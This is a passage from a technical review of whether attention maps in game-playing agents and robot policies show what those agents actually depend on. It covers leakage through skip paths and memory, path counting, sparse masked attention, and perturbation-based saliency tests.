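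The value mask may greatly affect what the agent learns. On Seaquest, the agent with both masks averaged 6,701.9 points, while the other three versions, including one without masks, averaged between 2,728.2 and 2,786.4. Only the agent with both masks learned to refill its oxygen. The value mask could have contributed to this only through training, but the difference may also be due to luck, because the scores come from the best of five training runs.

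Another test on Seaquest shows that closing skip paths is not enough to prevent leakage. Itaya and colleagues painted a full oxygen gauge into the image while the submarine was rising for air. The submarine rose for two more displayed frames and then dived. They conclude that the gauge strongly affects the agent's behavior, even though the policy mask had been dark over it since the first edited frame. If so, information about the gauge may have come through the agent's visual memory, or through the darkening itself, since this agent's policy layers can detect which cells the mask has dimmed.

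S3TA has no visual skip path, but its policy and value estimate share the same four answers, so a bright area on its attention map may matter only to the value estimate. For example, the agent attends to the on-screen score, which Mott and colleagues consider important for calculating that estimate.

### Self-attention and relational agents

In self-attention, every cell has its own query, so the result is another full grid instead of a few answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019) inserted one or two self-attention steps between the convolutional layers of a standard Atari network. Their default design adds the attention result to the previous layer's output. Two "pure" variants pass on only the attention result.

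Removing the skip path usually lowered the score. The default design outscored the pure variant in seven of ten games with one attention step and in nine with two. The largest loss was on Demon Attack, where the two-step agent fell from 329,837 points to 5,510. Each variant had only three training runs, but the two-step losses occurred in too many games to be explained by a single outlier. Designers evidently have a practical reason to keep skip paths, even though they weaken the attention map.

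The pure variants are not bottlenecks like S3TA's either. The first layer of the standard network produces 20 × 20 cells, so self-attention after it computes 400 maps, one per reading cell. A region is unattended only if it is dark on all 400. Manchin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by displaying a map computed from the gradient of the chosen action's score at the network's last convolutional layer. This gradient includes the effect of the skip path, but the map it produces is not an attention map.

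In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) built an agent for Box-World, a puzzle in a 12 × 12 room where keys open coloured boxes and one box contains a gem. The agent treats each cell of its feature map, labelled with its coordinates, as an entity. In each attention block, the entities attend to one another, a small network processes each entity's attention output, and the agent adds the result to the entity's original vector and normalises the sum. After the last block, the agent takes the maximum of each channel over all cells and computes the policy from these maxima.

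Even if no other cell attends to a box in the corner, the box's vector passes through every block along the residual connections. If that vector has the largest value in some channel after the last block, it alone determines what the policy receives in that channel.

Zambaldi and colleagues make a more modest claim, using the attention weights to show which objects the network relates to each other. One head connects each key mostly to the locks it opens. The same pattern appeared when they replaced colours with arbitrary codes, so the head was not simply matching colours. The relational agent solved over 98% of levels, compared with under 75% for agents with convolutional blocks in place of attention. After training on levels that required opening at most 4 boxes, it still solved over 88% of levels that required opening 6 to 10, while the agent without attention solved at most 5%. Attention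 clearly matters to this agent, but none of these results shows that the agent did not use objects with low weights.

### Counting the paths

With several attention layers, information can also travel through intermediaries. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move, keep track of such routes by counting paths. Each layer $l$ has a mask $M^l$ of zeros and ones, with $M^l_{ij} = 1$ if token $i$ may read token $j$. (A token is one of the vectors that a transformer processes.) The path matrix is

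$$\bar{A} = (M^L + I)\cdots(M^2 + I)(M^1 + I)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and represents the residual connections. The entry $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the number of routes from input token $j$ to output token $i$.

Take three tokens and two layers. In layer 1, token 1 reads token 2. In layer 2, token 3 reads token 1. Then

$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\0&1&0\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

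The bottom row shows that token 3 can depend on all three tokens. Information from token 2 reaches it through token 1, and neither mask links tokens 2 and 3 directly. Adding the two masks would miss this route. Multiplying them without the identity would find it, but would miss token 3's own content and its link to token 1.

The order of the layers matters too. If token 3 reads token 1 before token 1 reads token 2, nothing from token 2 reaches token 3.

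If the path count is zero, no content can flow while the masks stay fixed. A positive count shows only that a route exists, because the layers along it may not use what they receive. Lei and colleagues argue that cutting off low soft-attention weights cannot replace such masks, since a trained network can give a necessary token a lower weight than an irrelevant one. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same path matrix to study which parts of a physical system affect each other.

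### Sparse Masked Attention Policies

Horsch and colleagues adapted path counting to game-playing agents in February 2026. They begin by criticising agents that multiply the image by a learned mask before processing it. The mask is supposed to help the agent generalise by removing information, but the network that computes it takes in the whole screen and is not guaranteed to pick sensible regions in a level it was not trained on.

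Their agent instead masks the links between tokens. A convolutional network turns the screen into tokens, and the agent adds position codes. For every pair of tokens in every attention layer, it then draws a mask entry at random:

$$M^l_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\Big(\sigma\big((Q^l_m K^{l\top}_m)_{ij} + \beta\big)\Big)$$

The matrices $Q_m$ and $K_m$ hold queries and keys used only for masking, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta$ sets how many links are open at the start of training. In the first layer, each entry depends on just two tokens, whereas an image mask can depend on everything. A final attention step condenses the tokens into one vector for the policy.

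Training adds a penalty for deviating from a target share of open paths:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{|A^{\text{out}}|}{\mu}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $|A^{\text{out}}|$ is the number of open paths from the input to the final vector, $\mu$ is the largest possible number of such paths, and the target $\alpha$ is 5%. Because the difference is squared, the penalty also applies to an agent that uses fewer paths than the target.

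Horsch and colleagues tested the design on ten Procgen games. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then played 100 unseen levels. The table gives average scores on the unseen levels over 10 training runs.

| Game | Convolutional network | Dense attention | Dense attention with image mask | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 |
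| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| Climber | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 |
| Coinrun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| Fruitbot | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 |
| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |
| Starpilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 |

Sparse masked attention beat dense attention in all ten games, and the convolutional network scored slightly higher only in Coinrun. The image mask helped in four games and hurt in six, which fits the criticism. Horsch and colleagues say the gain in Maze was small because finding a way through a maze requires information from most of the screen.

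Better generalisation explains only part of the sparse agent's advantage, because the agent also learned more on the training levels. In Dodgeball, it scored 13.24 on those levels, compared with 5.33 for dense attention. In eight of the ten games, its score fell by more points than dense attention's between training and unseen levels. Sparse masks seem to make these agents better players overall and less dependent on the details of particular levels.

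### What the path penalty guarantees

An agent can meet the 5% path target exactly while its action still depends on every part of the image. With 64 tokens and two attention layers before the final step, there are up to $64 \times 65^2 = 270{,}400$ paths, and 5% of them is 13,520. Connecting every token to the output takes only 64 paths. The path count of a region's tokens is needed to tell whether the agent excluded that region on a given frame.

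The count must also include every residual connection. Horsch and colleagues give the general formula with an identity matrix at each layer, but the recursion they print for their own agent starts from the first mask without one. Taken literally, it would assign zero paths to a token that no token attends to in the first layer, even if the residual connection preserves that token's content and the final step attends to it. They say they use the same calculation as Lei and colleagues, so the omission is probably a notation error.

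Even a correct count covers tokens, not pixels. The tokens' receptive fields overlap, so an enemy in a region with no open path can still affect a neighbouring token that has one. Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that they assume features are "somewhat localized and separated".

The masks can also carry information. Suppose token 1 can read tokens 2 and 3, which have equal match scores and values of 2 and 6. With both links open, token 1 reads their average, 4. If an enemy at token 3 makes the agent close the link from token 3, token 1 reads 2, and the path count from token 3 to token 1 is zero. The result still depends on token 3, because without the enemy the link would have been open and token 1 would have read 4.

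A single closed link is a noisy signal because the agent draws its masks at random, but with 64 tokens each layer draws 4,096 of them. To separate this leak from the flow of content, one could edit token 3 and recompute the action twice, once with the old masks and once with new ones. Horsch and colleagues designed their masks to improve generalisation and did not test for this leak. The pairwise design keeps the leak local in the first layer, where a link can reveal information only about the two tokens it joins.

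The formula that Lei and colleagues print for SPARTAN has a further leak because it divides by a sum over all tokens, including those behind closed links. If an open and a closed token have equal match scores, the open one gets a weight of one half. If the closed token's score then rises by 5, the open token's weight falls to 0.7%, although no path connects the closed token to the result. Horsch and colleagues remove this effect by summing over the open links only.

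### Attention maps in robot policies

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They are usually large transformers with residual connections in every layer. Several studies from 2026 compared what these models attend to with what changes their actions.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (*VLA-Trace*, 2026) blocked particular links in two such models, OpenVLA and π0.5, while the models performed simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In the rows below, the tokens that produce the action could not read the image directly, or could not read the text. Each figure is the percentage of 200 attempts that succeeded.

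| Model | Blocked link | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | action to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | action to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | action to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | action to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |

OpenVLA still succeeded in 44% of the Spatial tasks when attention from action tokens to image tokens was blocked, even though a map of that attention would be completely black. Image information probably reached the action tokens through the text tokens, as in the three-token route from the path-counting example. In OpenVLA the text follows the image, so the text tokens can attend to the image and the action tokens can then attend to the text.

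Some of these successes could instead come from memorised movements that need no image. But when Shi and colleagues blocked the links between image and text, success fell to zero on all four sets of tasks, even though the action tokens could still read the image. This favours the indirect route, unless the block also damaged the text tokens. In π0.5, image and text tokens can read each other too, but the indirect route was almost useless without the direct one, a difference that could not have been predicted by counting paths alone.

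The most attended image patch is also a poor summary of what these models use. On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA's most attended patch lay on the robot or a task object in 96% of cases. But about 41% of its attention to the image fell elsewhere, and hiding the background lowered its average success rate.

*FocusVLA* (2026) describes another indirect route in an earlier robot policy, VLA-Adapter. That policy can read image tokens directly or use action queries, vectors that already contain information from the image. *FocusVLA* reports that the policy relies on the action queries because they are easier to use, and that it uses little visual detail, which makes its movements imprecise. A map of the policy's direct attention to the image would omit whatever information came through the action queries.

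*STAR* (2026) describes a method that steers a robot policy by editing its hidden state, the vectors that residual connections carry from layer to layer. The attention maps in three late layers looked much the same after the edit, and the share of attention on the task object changed little. This shows that a transformer's internal state can change in ways that affect the action without a visible change in its attention. It is not leakage in the strict sense, because the edit does not bring in information from a part of the image that is dark in the attention map.

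The attention maps still contain useful information. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) altered irrelevant parts of the image in 1,000 recorded episodes of π0.5 and measured how closely changes in the attention map tracked changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for three kinds of alteration. A map made by blurring random sets of patches and recording the effect on the action reached 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72. This second map has an advantage because its scores are calculated from changes in the action.

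## Testing what the whole agent depends on

An experimenter can test whether the agent depends on part of the screen by editing that part and recording how the action changes, without knowing which route the information takes. Small weights, mixed cells, the choice of locations, memory and skip paths can all carry the edit, and the action reflects their combined effect. It is hard to choose edits that are meaningful to the agent and to work out afterwards which route was responsible.

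### Blurring one spot at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a widely used test of this kind. They mix the current frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy of it, $A(I_t)$:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $M(i,j)$ is a soft round spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is blurred around $(i,j)$ and practically unchanged elsewhere. The saliency of that location is

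$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the agent's raw action scores before the softmax, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence of frames with only the last one blurred. Greydanus and colleagues compute this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 frame. They chose blurring because covering a spot with a grey square adds new edges and colours. A blurred ball is still on the screen, but its position is less certain.

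Using raw scores can produce false alarms. If a blur raised all the scores by 1 in a game with six actions, the saliency would be 3, although the action probabilities would not change. Mott and colleagues avoided this by using the probabilities in their version of the test.

To validate the method, Greydanus and colleagues planted a feature whose importance they knew. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and encoded the expert's preferred action in a few pixels at the top of each frame, while control agents received random values there. The two groups looked alike in play, but their saliency maps were clearly different. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that this is the only case in which they verified the saliency. For an ordinary agent, nobody knows the true reason for an action, so there is nothing to check a map against. A planted hint could also be used to test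 attention agents. If an agent followed a hint in the corner while its attention map showed no attention there, the map would be incomplete.

### Blur saliency and attention in S3TA

Mott and colleagues compared blur saliency with S3TA's attention maps on Ms. Pac-Man, separately for the policy and the value estimate. Blurring affected the policy mostly near Pac-Man, in an area that one attention head also covered. The value estimate was sensitive to paths further ahead, which another head covered. They concluded that the saliency map "corresponds well" with the attention map, but they based this on a visual match in selected frames and gave no statistic for how well the maps agree.

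The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the feedforward baseline's policy saliency had a similar, though less sharp, overall structure. The area around Pac-Man probably matters to any competent player, so the two maps could agree even if S3TA's attention restricted nothing.

A test for leakage would have to measure the saliency in the dark areas of the attention map. If 80% of the saliency fell on bright areas, the overlay would look like a good match even though the other 20% fell on dark ones. Blurring one spot at a time can also miss information that is spread over the screen, such as a count of enemies, or that appears in two places at once.

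### Painting objects into the game

An experimenter can also add an object instead of removing detail, as Mott and colleagues did with the fish they painted into Seaquest. Itaya and colleagues did something similar with Mask-Attention A3C, painting a fish back in as soon as the agent destroyed one. Both the policy mask and the value mask covered the painted fish in the next displayed frame, and the submarine attacked it one frame later.

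By contrast, when Itaya and colleagues painted in a full oxygen gauge, the policy mask stayed dark over the gauge, although the submarine soon dived. The value mask covered the whole gauge only in the two frames in which the submarine dived. The researchers interpret the policy mask as showing what matters for the present action, and the value mask as showing what matters over a longer stretch of the game. Confirming that the gauge caused the dive would require an unedited run from the same moment, because a submarine that reaches the surface normally refills and dives anyway.

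The four possible outcomes of such a test support different conclusions:

| Map over the edited area | Action changes | Action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Attended content matters | This attended content did not matter here |
| Dark | Leakage | No leakage from this particular edit |

Both fish tests belong in the top left cell. They show that the agents use what they attend to, but the fish attracted attention at once, so the tests could not show whether the agents also respond to things they don't attend to. Of the three tests, only the gauge test bears on the bottom row. Ruling out leakage would take many different edits in dark areas, because the lack of an effect from one edit is only weak evidence that another would have none.

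### Claims checked against the game's state

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with a more direct experiment. None of the nine claims based on attention maps did, five of which came from Mott and colleagues and four from Nikulin and colleagues. The count slightly understates the evidence, because the fish test bears on the claim that S3TA attends to enemies.

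They then tested three claims of their own on agents that use the standard Atari network without an attention step. Their software, ToyBox, reimplements Atari games so that an experimenter can change the game's state, such as an enemy's position. The game then draws the new screen without blurs or pasted edges.

In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the gap when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. The highlight grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, so it depended on the gap's location as well as its presence.

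In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways, for example by freezing it or making it count down from 3,000, and averaged 50 runs for each. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, to different degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For one type of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The agent evidently depended on the score display, but the map showed almost nothing about how. Some of the loss may also have occurred because the edits were unfamiliar to the agent, since the score never counts down in normal play.

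The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot establish them. Their experiments did not measure leakage because the agents had no attention bottleneck, but the method also applies to agents that have one. A researcher could use ToyBox to place an enemy in a dark part of an attention map without changing anything else on the screen.

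### Benchmarks of saliency methods

Saliency maps are useful for checking attention maps only if the saliency maps are accurate. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five saliency methods on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 game states per game.

One test replaced the agent's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This should change a faithful map a great deal. The blur maps changed comparatively little when the test randomized the output layer, although that layer affects the action most directly. Measuring the effect on the chosen action alone, instead of on all actions together, largely fixed this.

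The other test started from a completely obscured frame and revealed 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is good, the agent's output should recover quickly, which gives a high score. The table shows the average scores on Ms. Pac-Man for the agent's value output, with two ways of obscuring the frame.

| Saliency method | Frame obscured with black | Frame obscured with random pixels |
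|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random masks (RISE) | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Random map, for comparison | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Black squares scored best of all the methods when the hidden pixels were replaced with black, but below a random map when they were replaced with random values. Switching to grey squares raised the score with random values to 2.98 and lowered the score with black to about the level of a random map. A saliency map therefore partly reflects how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage. Huber and colleagues also found that methods differ in whether they capture the value of the situation or the choice of action. SARFA, which worked best for the choice of action, never highlighted the on-screen score in the maps they inspected, whereas the other methods regularly did. When a saliency or attention map highlights the on-screen score, that score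 may therefore have little to do with the agent's action.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a separate network, VisionMask, to explain an agent whose parameters stay fixed. VisionMask produces one mask for each possible action. The part of the frame that the chosen action's mask keeps should lead the agent to that action, and the rest should leave it with no preference. Training is also contrastive, pushing the masks for other actions away from the chosen action's mask. The table gives the percentage of test frames on which the agent still chose its original action when given the masked frame.

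| Game | VisionMask | Blur saliency used as a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 | 16.9 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 27.4 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 44.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 | 46.1 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 | 75.2 |
| Highway driving | 98.1 | 92.7 |

The comparison favors VisionMask, because Greydanus and colleagues did not design their maps to be used as masks. It also tests only whether the kept pixels are enough to produce the action, not whether the agent ignores the rest. Because the mask network sees the whole frame and trains on the agent's responses, it could learn mask shapes that trigger the right action even when the kept pixels are not the ones the agent normally uses. Removing the highlighted objects is a better check. In one Super Mario frame, removing a dangerous plant changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right.

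Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked saliency throughout training. Their agents have no attention step, so they use "attention" to mean the share of saliency that falls on each object. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO. When the colour of the bricks was changed, in a test with ten agents per method, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected.

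They also changed the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks, two areas that received little saliency, and found no measurable effect on any group. Attention-bottleneck agents need the same kind of test, one that edits only the regions that receive little attention. However, individual actions can change even when the score does not, and colour is only one of the ways a region can differ.

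### Frames unlike any in training

The main objection to these tests is that a blurred, blacked-out or recoloured frame is unlike anything the agent saw in training. Atrey and colleagues say such edits are not "naturalistic" and warn that the network's output may not be well defined for them. The agent might react to the edit itself, which would make the region look more important than it is. It might also fail to react because the edit doesn't resemble anything it has learned to recognise. Zuo and colleagues also object that an edited frame isn't guaranteed to be physically meaningful. Their own results depend on how they fill the hidden area. In Super Mario Bros, a score for how quickly the highest-ranked pixels restore the action was 67.5 with the game's background colour, 56.9 with blur and 51.7 with black.

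The experimenter can instead replace the region with the same region from another real frame. Every pixel then comes from the game, and a moving enemy or an empty corridor looks as it did in training. The combined frame can still be impossible, with two Pac-Men or none, so the replacement has to fit the rest of the screen, and its border should not cut through an object. As a control, the experimenter can swap in a region that shows the same thing, such as one empty corridor for another. Any change in the action then comes from the border or from trivial differences. Changing the game's state, as Atrey and colleagues did, avoids these borders where the software allows it.

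How much the objection matters depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a dark region *cannot* affect the action, a single reproducible response to an edit refutes it, even if the edit is unrealistic. But only realistic edits can show whether the region matters in ordinary play.

### Separating the routes

A realistic edit to a dark region shows whether information leaks, but not how it gets through. Repeating the edit while blocking the routes one after another can show how. For S3TA, the test would work as follows.

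First, choose a region that has been dark on all four attention maps for ten steps. Replace it in those ten frames and in the current one with content from another real stretch of play. Replay the recorded actions and rewards so that nothing else differs, and start each trial from a saved copy of the agent's memory, because a recurrent agent would otherwise remember earlier trials. Then compute the action probabilities at the current step under four conditions:

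- **Everything free.** The agent processes all the edited frames normally.
- **Memory reset.** Both LSTMs return to the states they had in the unedited recording (not to blank ones), so only the edit to the current frame can have an effect.
- **Memory reset, maps frozen.** The agent also uses the four attention maps from the unedited frame, but it recomputes the contents of all feature cells.
- **Memory reset, maps frozen, outside cells fixed.** Only the cells inside the region receive new content. All other cells keep their original values.

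The numbers below are invented. The last column is the total variation distance from the unedited run.

| Condition | Left | Right | Stay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Everything free | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Memory reset | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Memory reset, maps frozen | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Memory reset, maps frozen, outside cells fixed | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

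The total leakage in this example is 0.30, enough to change the preferred action from left to right. Resetting the memory removes 0.12, which came from earlier frames, including through the queries. Freezing the attention maps removes another 0.11, which came from attention moving in response to the edit. Holding the cells outside the region fixed removes 0.06, which had reached the answers because those cells mix in information from their surroundings. The last 0.01 came through the small weights on the region itself. An experimenter who only cut off the small weights, as in the S3TA cutoff test, would have missed nearly all of the leakage.

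The distance of 0.11 combines two effects of moving the attention maps. Their new shape carries information through the position channels, and the agent also reads different content. A further run could let the maps change while every cell keeps its original content. If the distance in that run were 0.08, the new shape would account for most of the 0.11. Resetting one LSTM at a time would separate information the attention heads had read earlier from information that had spread through the feature map before the attention step.

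The distances add up here because each route shifts probability away from moving left. In a real agent, one route could cancel another, and the size of each difference could depend on the order in which the experimenter blocks the routes, so it would also help to measure each route alone. The agent never combines frozen maps with new content by itself, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies inside the network. It does not apply to the first condition, which changes only the image. That condition measures the total leakage, and the others give an approximate breakdown.

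Some of these conditions change for other designs. AttentionAgent's controller receives only coordinates, so freezing the selected patches blocks everything from the current frame and leaves only the choice of patches and the memory to compare. An agent that may have a skip path needs one more run, with the entire output of the attention step held fixed. Any effect the current frame still has must then have bypassed attention. In S3TA that effect should be exactly zero, so the run is a useful check on the software.

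No published study appears to have made this full comparison on an attention-bottleneck agent. The cutoff test on S3TA and the inversion test on Mask-Attention A3C changed only the weights and measured only the score. The gauge test edited the image but did not separate the routes. In the closest experiment, Shi and colleagues blocked individual attention links in robot policies, but they measured whether tasks succeeded and did not also edit unattended parts of the image.
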